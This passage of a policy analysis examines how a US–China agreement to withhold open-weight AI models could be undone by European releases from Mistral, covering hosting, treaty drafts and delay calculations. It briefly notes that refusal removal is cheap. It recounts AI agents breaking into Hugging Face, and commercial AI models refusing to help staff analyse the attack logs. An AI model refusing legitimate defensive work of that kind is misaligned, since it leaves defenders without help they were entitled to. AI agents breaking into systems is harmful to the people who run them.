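Even with these promises, Nvidia would have to obey the law. TechRadar's *'The planets aligned'* quotes its filing as warning investors that "Government restrictions may negatively impact our business and the Hugging Face platform". These include restrictions on Chinese models, which Fox Business reports Nvidia named as a risk to Hugging Face's business.

Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face would not give Washington any new legal authority over the site, because American law applies to it whoever owns it. But the site's owner would have more to lose. Nvidia needs many export licences for its chips, which Hugging Face today does not, and officials could bring up a French model on the site while discussing a chip shipment worth billions. Nvidia could also use its better lawyers and greater influence in Washington to resist. As with chips, it would probably fight harder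 for the whole market than for Mistral alone.

Until the deal closes, the Justice Department's review gives both companies another reason to avoid a quarrel with the administration. European regulators are also likely to examine the purchase, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026). They could ask Nvidia to promise to treat European models equally, but that promise could not override an American order.

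### What an order to American hosts could block

Officials would first need a legal basis. American sanctions law exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on this exemption when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. No court has decided whether the exemption covers model weights. Hugging Face could also invoke the First Amendment, but Mistral can't because it is based in Paris.

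Congress could pass a new law instead. In 2024 it barred American app stores and hosting companies from distributing TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. That law was aimed at countries the United States classes as foreign adversaries, and France is not one of them. Still, the case suggests that Congress can stop American companies from distributing foreign technology if it can show a serious security reason, and a formal agreement with China on dangerous models would help it show one.

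The effect would depend on which companies received the order.

| Companies | What would stop | What would continue |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Downloads from its site, including automatic ones by other software | Mistral's own servers, torrents and existing copies |
| GitHub | Official copies of much of the software used to run models | Copies on developers' machines and on European code sites |
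| Microsoft, Amazon and Google | Sales of access to the model, even from their European data centres | Sales by Mistral and European hosts, and private use |

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, is mainly a site for code. It blocks ordinary files larger than 100 megabytes, so it was never a practical place for the weights of Large 4. But its history shows how an American host might react to an order. In August 2022 the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of cryptocurrency payments. GitHub deleted the project's code, which the law did not require, and suspended its developers' accounts. The code never disappeared, and Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, soon put a copy back on GitHub for teaching and research. The Treasury then explained that sharing the code was legal, and GitHub restored the original in September.

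Model weights have leaked in a similar way. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to its first Llama models, and about a week later someone published the weights as a torrent. Meta asked Hugging Face and GitHub to take down copies and related tools, but people went on sharing the files elsewhere. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's early customers posted a compressed version of an unpublished Mistral model on Hugging Face. If Mistral supplied its strongest model only to selected customers, as it might under a US–China agreement, one of them could leak that model too.

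### Moving a terabyte without Hugging Face

Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023 by posting a BitTorrent link on Twitter, so people could download it without relying on an American host. People who download a file through BitTorrent also send pieces of it to others, so there is no central server to shut down. The link contains a digital fingerprint, which the software uses to find other users and to check that nobody has altered the pieces. The file stays available as long as the people online hold a complete copy between them.

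Mistral 7B has 7.3 billion weights at two bytes each, or about 15 gigabytes. Large 4, at about 1,050 gigabytes, is 70 times as large. On a connection of one gigabit per second, which many universities and companies exceed, the download would take

1.05 × 10^12 × 8 ÷ 10^9 = 8,400 seconds,

or 2 hours and 20 minutes. At 100 megabits per second it would take almost a day. This is inconvenient for someone at home, but that person could not run the model anyway.

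A server with a ten-gigabit-per-second connection could send out about 100 copies of the weights a day. If 10,000 organisations wanted them in the first week, Mistral would need at least 14 such servers running at full speed, or fewer if downloaders shared pieces by BitTorrent. Any large European hosting company could provide the servers within hours.

Running the model is harder than moving it. All the examples in Mistral's documentation use eight accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, according to News.at. At $3 an hour for each chip, a server with eight would cost

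8 × $3 × 24 = $576 a day.

A criminal group or an intelligence service could pay that easily, and could rent the server under a false name or from a company outside the United States. Cloud providers have a name on file for whoever rents their largest machines, but they can't easily see which weights a customer has loaded.

Most people will use a model of this size only through a company that runs it for them, and a government can find those companies. An American bank would not download a forbidden model by BitTorrent, because its lawyers would object, and many small developers would choose a model that their usual tools could fetch. Blocking American hosts would therefore considerably reduce ordinary and commercial use, including use by people who defend networks, but it would do much less to stop a determined attacker.

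It would also stop some unskilled attackers, who could not set up eight accelerators themselves. But one criminal with the weights could sell access to many others. Someone could also distil Large 4 into a smaller model that fits on cheaper hardware and downloads faster.

### Could European hosts take over?

Mistral could put the weights on its own servers the day Hugging Face removed them. Its web address would be vulnerable to American pressure, because an American company operates the technical registry for .ai addresses. Mistral could avoid this by using a .fr or .eu address.

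Commercial hosting would take longer to replace. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have most of the European cloud market, and their customers can't all move at once. Mistral's 3,800 training chips would make 475 eight-chip servers, but any server it used for customers couldn't be used for training. French and German companies such as Scaleway, OVHcloud and Hetzner could add capacity if they obtained the chips. A few large customers could probably switch within weeks, but replacing everything the American clouds supply would take a year or more.

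Nobody could quickly rebuild all of Hugging Face. Its users added about 2 million repositories (folders for models, data or applications) in the first ten months of 2026, according to IT之家's *Hugging Face 开源生态报告* (2026). They also use it to search for models, compare them and discuss their faults, and much other software downloads models from it automatically. But a haven would need to host only the few models above the release threshold, of which Europe might produce one or two a year. Users can point Hugging Face's download software at another site by changing one setting. Many people in China, where Hugging Face is blocked, already do this to reach copies of the site.

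Without Hugging Face, people would have more trouble telling genuine weights from altered ones. An altered model could give bad advice or insert security flaws into the code it writes. Mistral could reduce this risk by publishing the cryptographic hash of each weights file on its own site and through several trusted institutions, such as universities.

European hosts would be safe from American pressure only if they could do without American business. OVHcloud has data centres in the United States, so Washington could act against it directly. The EU's blocking statute forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign sanctions, and the Commission could extend it to cover American measures against Mistral. But many large European companies still left Iran in 2018, because they feared losing the American market more than breaking European law. A publicly funded computing centre, or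 a small host with only European customers, would have less to lose, so the weights would be safer there.

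## Draft agreements and countries outside them: how much a European release would undo

Washington could put pressure on Mistral's chip supply, investors and hosting sites without Beijing's help. An agreement with China could also set out what both powers would do about countries that refused to sign. Neither government has published such an agreement, but researchers outside government have drafted one.

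### A treaty with penalties for outsiders

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every kind of thinking. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group that considers such AI a threat to human survival.

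Under their draft, nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP, whether or not they meant to publish it. Mistral Large 4 probably took ten to twenty times that much. Smaller runs above 10^22 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre. The coalition could also prohibit research that makes general-purpose models more capable or cheaper to train, and member states would then have to stop anyone from funding, teaching or publishing it.

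Weights already in circulation would remain available. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and accept that nobody can stop people from using the public ones. They would instead limit further training of older models to 10^23 FLOP. Mistral's 3,800 chips, running at 30 percent of their rated speed, would reach that limit in ten hours. Removing a model's refusals takes far less compute, so the limit would not prevent it.

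Members would also have to keep any group of AI chips stronger than 16 of Nvidia's H100s in a declared, monitored building. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and a Grace Blackwell chip about 2,500 trillion, so a server with eight Grace Blackwells counts as

8 × 2,500 ÷ 989 = 20 H100s.

A hospital in a member state therefore could not run the full Large 4 on such a server in its own building. It could still run the compressed version on four chips, which count as only 10 H100s.

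Countries outside the coalition would normally get no new AI chips or chipmaking machines. They could rent monitored chips inside it, although Scher and colleagues mention that members could end this too. Access to chips is thus the main reward for joining. But chips that a country already has would keep working, and Mistral's cluster could reach the training limit in

10^24 ÷ (3,800 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.3) = 3.5 × 10^5 seconds,

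or about four days.

Scher and colleagues therefore allow members to go further, starting with diplomacy, sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans. As a last resort, a member could sabotage AI projects by cyberattack, seize chips or destroy them by military force, and the other members would promise not to retaliate if that member followed the rules. Members would assume that anyone who exceeded the training limit without permission was trying to build superintelligence. If France stayed outside and Mistral trained another model the size of Large 4, members would have to treat that as an attempt to build superintelligence.

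An airstrike on a data centre near Paris is hardly credible, since France has nuclear weapons and belongs to NATO. Sanctions or sabotage are easier to imagine. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for their agreement, and they suggest starting with smaller steps, such as the United States and China developing standards for open-weight models that could help people make biological and similar weapons. Those standards are much closer to a withholding agreement than the full treaty is.

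### A treaty that Europe has mostly joined

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a workshop paper from July, Finke (2026) asks how such an agreement should end. The paper assumes a limit on training compute, as in the 2025 draft, but it also assumes that all NATO members sign along with China. Finke expects the signatories to press other countries to join, and considers the case where some weaker countries stay out.

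This assumption rules out most of Europe as a haven. Britain and most of the EU, including France and Germany, would be bound. Austria, Cyprus, Ireland and Malta are in the EU but not in NATO, and Switzerland is in neither. Apertus, a model built by Swiss universities, already exceeds the limit in the 2025 draft. But Switzerland is far from the frontier and would fit Finke's description of a weaker outsider.

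Finke mainly worries that a country outside the agreement might catch up. In Finke's example, such a country acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and starts building a data centre. Signatories would need time to respond, and developers built the fastest frontier data centre in about four months. Finke therefore recommends letting a signatory leave at four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Scher and colleagues would require twelve months' notice, and the departing country would have to hand over its large chip clusters or make them unusable.

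Finke's version of the agreement would last five years. A new organisation would spend that time working out when members could safely relax the limits. If members could not agree on its proposals, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. If no capable outsider existed, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw.

A similar problem could arise with a withholding agreement. If Mistral won over the users of Chinese open models, Chinese developers would press Beijing to withdraw from the agreement. A European release might then do more harm by ending the agreement than by making one strong model available.

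Beijing might need an explicit exit clause to leave the agreement lawfully. Finke cites the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sometimes lets a country leave because of a fundamental change in circumstances, and gives as a likely example the chance that a country outside the agreement could overtake the signatories. But the convention covers only changes that the parties did not foresee. Mistral has published weights since 2023, so negotiators could hardly claim that they had not foreseen another release.

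### Why a ban on release alone leaves Europe free

Both proposals limit training, which governments can restrict partly by controlling chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains how inspectors could check such a limit. They would locate the chips, then examine how each data centre had used them, until the computing time still unexplained was too little for a forbidden training run. If only a few countries have many chips, fewer governments need to cooperate.

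Inspectors would learn little about publication from these checks. A ban on release alone would let OpenAI and DeepSeek train models of any size, and training uses chips in the same way whether the weights are later published or kept secret. Inspectors could ask for better security to keep weights inside a data centre, but that would not stop a developer from choosing to publish them.

| | Ban on large training runs | Ban on releasing strong weights |
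|---|---|---|
| What inspectors check | How data centres use their chips | What developers have published |
| When they can find a violation | Possibly during training | After the weights are out |
| Effect of denying Europe new chips | Prevents larger training runs | Slows the next model, but not the release of a finished one |
| Best American and Chinese models | Improve slowly, if at all | Continue to improve in private |
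| What an outsider could do | Overtake the signatories | Publish models somewhat weaker than the best closed ones |

If France stayed outside, it could lawfully allow releases under either kind of agreement. Washington and Beijing could stop them more easily under a training ban, because withholding chips would directly serve the ban's purpose of limiting training. If the agreement banned releases instead, withholding chips would only punish Mistral for a release, since publishing a model takes just a file and an internet connection.

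A release ban would also be harder to justify to Europeans than a training limit. Washington could ask France to observe a training limit that American companies observed too. But if a release ban let those companies keep training stronger models and selling access to them, Mistral could reasonably complain that the agreement protected their business.

However, the signatories would have less to fear from Europe under a release ban than under a training ban, because American and Chinese defenders would usually have better models than the ones people could download from Europe. Under a training ban, a determined outsider could eventually build the most capable model in the world. Scher and colleagues expect a US–China agreement without global enforcement to fail this way, probably within a couple of years.

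### Whom withholding delays

Withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get a similar one. Commey (2026) formalizes this mathematically in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*. The other ways include developing a model, stealing weights, distilling a closed model, buying access through an intermediary and downloading a foreign release.

Commey gives each route a constant rate of success per year. A group needs only one route to work, so if the routes are independent, their rates add up:

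λ = λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + …

The average wait is 1/λ years. Suppose a criminal group's yearly rate is 0.2 for theft, 0.2 for distillation and 0.1 for training its own model. The total is 0.5, so the group would wait two years on average. If foreign releases added 1, the total would rise to 1.5 and the average wait would fall to eight months.

Commey then compares sophisticated adversaries, such as a foreign intelligence service, with ordinary defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain open-source software. If the adversaries' total rate is higher than the defenders' (λS > λD), withholding gives the adversaries an advantage, because on average they get a substitute sooner. In the paper's example, the rates are 0.95 and 0.70 a year, so adversaries wait 1.05 years on average and defenders wait 1.43.

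This doesn't prove that the developer should publish, because publication also helps people who could hardly get access any other way, including petty criminals, and nobody can recall the weights if publication causes harm. Commey includes these risks and finds that publishing with safeguards can be worthwhile even when experts can remove the safeguards, because they still deter less skilled attackers.

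The rates in Commey's paper are assumed, not measured, and the results depend heavily on them. The paper compares four release policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Keeping an AI model closed was best in 8 percent of combinations when the ranges of assumed values were narrow and in 32 percent when they were wide. The analysis is useful for seeing which facts matter, but governments can't rely on it to decide whether to withhold anything.

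The US and Chinese governments have strong models of their own, so a European release would give their intelligence services little. A US–China agreement to withhold open-weight models would mainly delay criminals and weaker states, along with the hospitals, small companies and researchers who rely on free models.

### What a European release would do to the delay

Commey treats a foreign release as a random event, but Mistral trails the leading developers by a fairly predictable interval. The calculation below extends Commey's model to a release on a known date. It isn't in the paper, and its numbers are only illustrative.

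Suppose the criminal group's other routes have a total rate of 0.5 a year, and a European developer is certain to publish an equivalent model after L years. The chance that the group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−0.5t). Adding up this chance over the time before the release gives an average wait of

(1 − e^(−0.5L)) ÷ 0.5 years.

Under the agreement, the group would wait two years if there were no European release. Only part of that wait is due to the agreement, because strong models also take time to become public without it. In 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. If that had continued, the group would have waited 0.31 years on average without the agreement. The table subtracts this to show how much delay the agreement adds.

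| European release | Average wait | Gain from the agreement | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 2.00 years | 1.69 years | – |
| After 2 years | 1.26 years | 0.96 years | 43% |
| After 1 year | 0.79 years | 0.48 years | 72% |
| After 6 months | 0.44 years | 0.14 years | 92% |

If Europe lagged by five to ten months, as estimated for Large 4, the agreement would lose 78 to 96 percent of its gain.

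This is close to the worst case for the agreement, because Mistral's lag might grow, or the company might keep its strongest model closed. If there were only an even chance of a release after one year, the average wait would be

0.5 × 0.79 + 0.5 × 2.00 = 1.39 years,

and the agreement would lose 36 percent of its gain.

People also need time and hardware to use the weights. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for Kimi K3, according to Commey. If the group needed three months to get the European model running, a release after one year would leave it with an average wait of 0.93 years instead of 0.79.

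The release would matter most to groups with few alternatives. If a gang's other routes had a rate of 0.1 a year, it would wait ten years on average without the European model and less than one year with it. For an intelligence service with Commey's rate of 0.95, the average wait would fall from 1.05 years to 0.65. Bessent wanted to keep strong models away from nonstate actors, so a European release would undo the part of the agreement he cared about most.

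### Does one outsider make the agreement pointless?

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) doubts that any single jurisdiction can contain open-weight models, because people anywhere can copy them. Gomes expects users to turn to unauthorised tools, foreign cloud services and suppliers beyond Western oversight if governments restrict access without offering a supervised alternative. One of the paper's examples is a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025.

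Such cases show that people get around restrictions. But a US–China agreement, unlike a restriction by one country alone, would cover the two countries that train almost all of the strongest models. Users who switched from DeepSeek to Mistral would also move to a company that the AI Office supervises, even if the Office could not see what they did with the weights.

Scher and colleagues reject partial agreements for a different reason. They think a single superintelligence could kill everyone, so delay helps little if an outsider eventually builds one. That makes sense if one accepts their view of the danger. But the harm from publishing a strong hacking model is more gradual, and defenders can reduce it if a delay gives them time.

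Commey gives a formula for the chance that defenders put protection in place before an adversary gets the model. It was designed for a developer that gives selected defenders early access and publishes later, but the publication date can equally be that of a European release. If μ is the rate at which defenders finish their work and λS is the rate of the adversary's other routes, the chance is

μ ÷ (μ + λS) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λS)L)).

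The table again uses 0.5 as the adversary's rate. On average, fast defenders need about five months (μ = 2.5, Commey's assumption) and slow ones two years (μ = 0.5).

| First public release | Fast defenders ready in time | Slow defenders ready in time |
|---|---|---|
| After 4 months, without an agreement | 53% | 14% |
| After 6 months | 65% | 20% |
| After 1 year | 79% | 32% |
| After 2 years | 83% | 43% |
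| Never | 83% | 50% |

For fast defenders, an agreement with a European release after one year is almost as good as one with no release. A browser company that can repair its software within months gets most of the agreement's benefit, while a water utility with twenty-year-old equipment gets much less and loses more from the European release. On these assumptions, the agreement is still worthwhile if Europe releases the model after a year, but nearly pointless for slow defenders if Europe releases it after six months.

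Each time closed models gained a new dangerous ability, defenders would have another year before a European model made it public. That delay would work well for software flaws, since a repaired flaw stays repaired. It would be much less useful against a model that could help someone make a dangerous virus, unless governments used the time to develop vaccines or tighten checks on who can buy synthetic DNA.

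Defenders also need access to the closed models during that year, and the models must not refuse their requests. In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Its staff tried to use commercial closed models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, but the models refused because the material contained real attack code. The staff finished the work by running GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, themselves, as Commey recounts. An agreement would leave GLM 5.2 in circulation, but staff in the same position a few years later would have only an ageing model unless Mistral had published a better one.

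Nobody knows how quickly defenders fix vulnerabilities. In July 2026, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse to pass AI-discovered vulnerabilities to the organisations that need to fix them. According to Commey, the announcement gave no figures for how long repairs took. Without such figures, governments can't tell whether an extra six months would lead to more repaired systems.

### The terms on which Europe might join

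Washington and Beijing would gain a lot from a European signature. If the European lag were one year and nobody else could publish a comparable model, the signature would raise the criminal group's average wait from 0.79 years to 2 years. If another outsider could publish one after two years, the wait would rise to only 1.26 years. That gain of 0.48 years would still match what the agreement achieved without Europe.

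The United States and China might prefer to pressure Mistral or make a private arrangement with it. Mistral might promise to sell its strongest model only to selected customers in exchange for contracts and a secure chip supply. This would be easier than negotiating with European governments, but the promise would not bind other European developers, and Mistral's next owners or managers might abandon it.

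If the two governments did approach Europe, four terms would matter most.

After the June 2026 order, Europeans would want more than an American guarantee of access to closed models. They could also ask for the right to resume publishing open-weight models if Washington cut off that access. Mistral could make the threat to publish credible by keeping finished weights ready to release.

In the 2025 draft, the United States and China are the only initial members of the Executive Council, and either can veto its decisions. The council can admit others, and Scher and colleagues mention countries with particular influence over AI development. That might include the Netherlands, which has ASML, and France, which has the strongest AI developer outside the United States and China. Amendments take effect once the council agrees, so European countries without a seat could be bound by a stricter limit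 they had not approved. But every new member would gain a veto, so Washington and Beijing would probably offer Europeans a place in the discussions and in the technical body that supervises the agreement, without a vote.

**Exit.** France could hardly accept the rule that a departing country must give up its large chip clusters, since leaving would end its AI industry. Finke's four months' notice is more acceptable, but it is based on the time needed to build a data centre. Under a release ban, the notice period should instead give defenders time to prepare. At Commey's rate for fast defenders, 57 percent would be ready after four months and 92 percent after twelve. A reasonable compromise would be to require a year's notice but let the country keep its chips.

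The agreement would have to let Mistral keep installing private copies of its weights on customers' own machines. A ban that also covered these installations would take away much of Mistral's business, and European governments would probably refuse it.

Countries that can't train their own models would also have a stake in these negotiations. Gomes argues that open weights are one of the few ways they can build their own AI capacity, and proposes supervised access under an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. If Europe joined without such an arrangement, countries such as Brazil and Kenya would lose what might be the last source of strong new open models. European governments could make access for these countries a condition of joining, but they might drop that condition in return for better terms for themselves.

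Europe could also follow the agreement without signing it. Scher and colleagues suggest this for Taiwan, which is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but admits inspectors and says it follows the treaty's principles. The EU could declare that it would observe the release threshold as long as Europeans had access to closed models. It would have no vote, but it could change its policy without waiting for a notice period to expire.

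Formally signing the agreement would take longer. It would touch on national security, so all 27 member states would probably have to approve it before the EU could join. France could sign alone and bind Mistral, but a developer in another member state could still publish its models. Britain and Switzerland would have to join separately.

Europe's bargaining position would be strongest shortly before Mistral finished its first model above the release threshold. Much earlier, Washington and Beijing might doubt that Mistral could build such a model. Once Mistral had published the model, European governments could offer restraint only on the next one.
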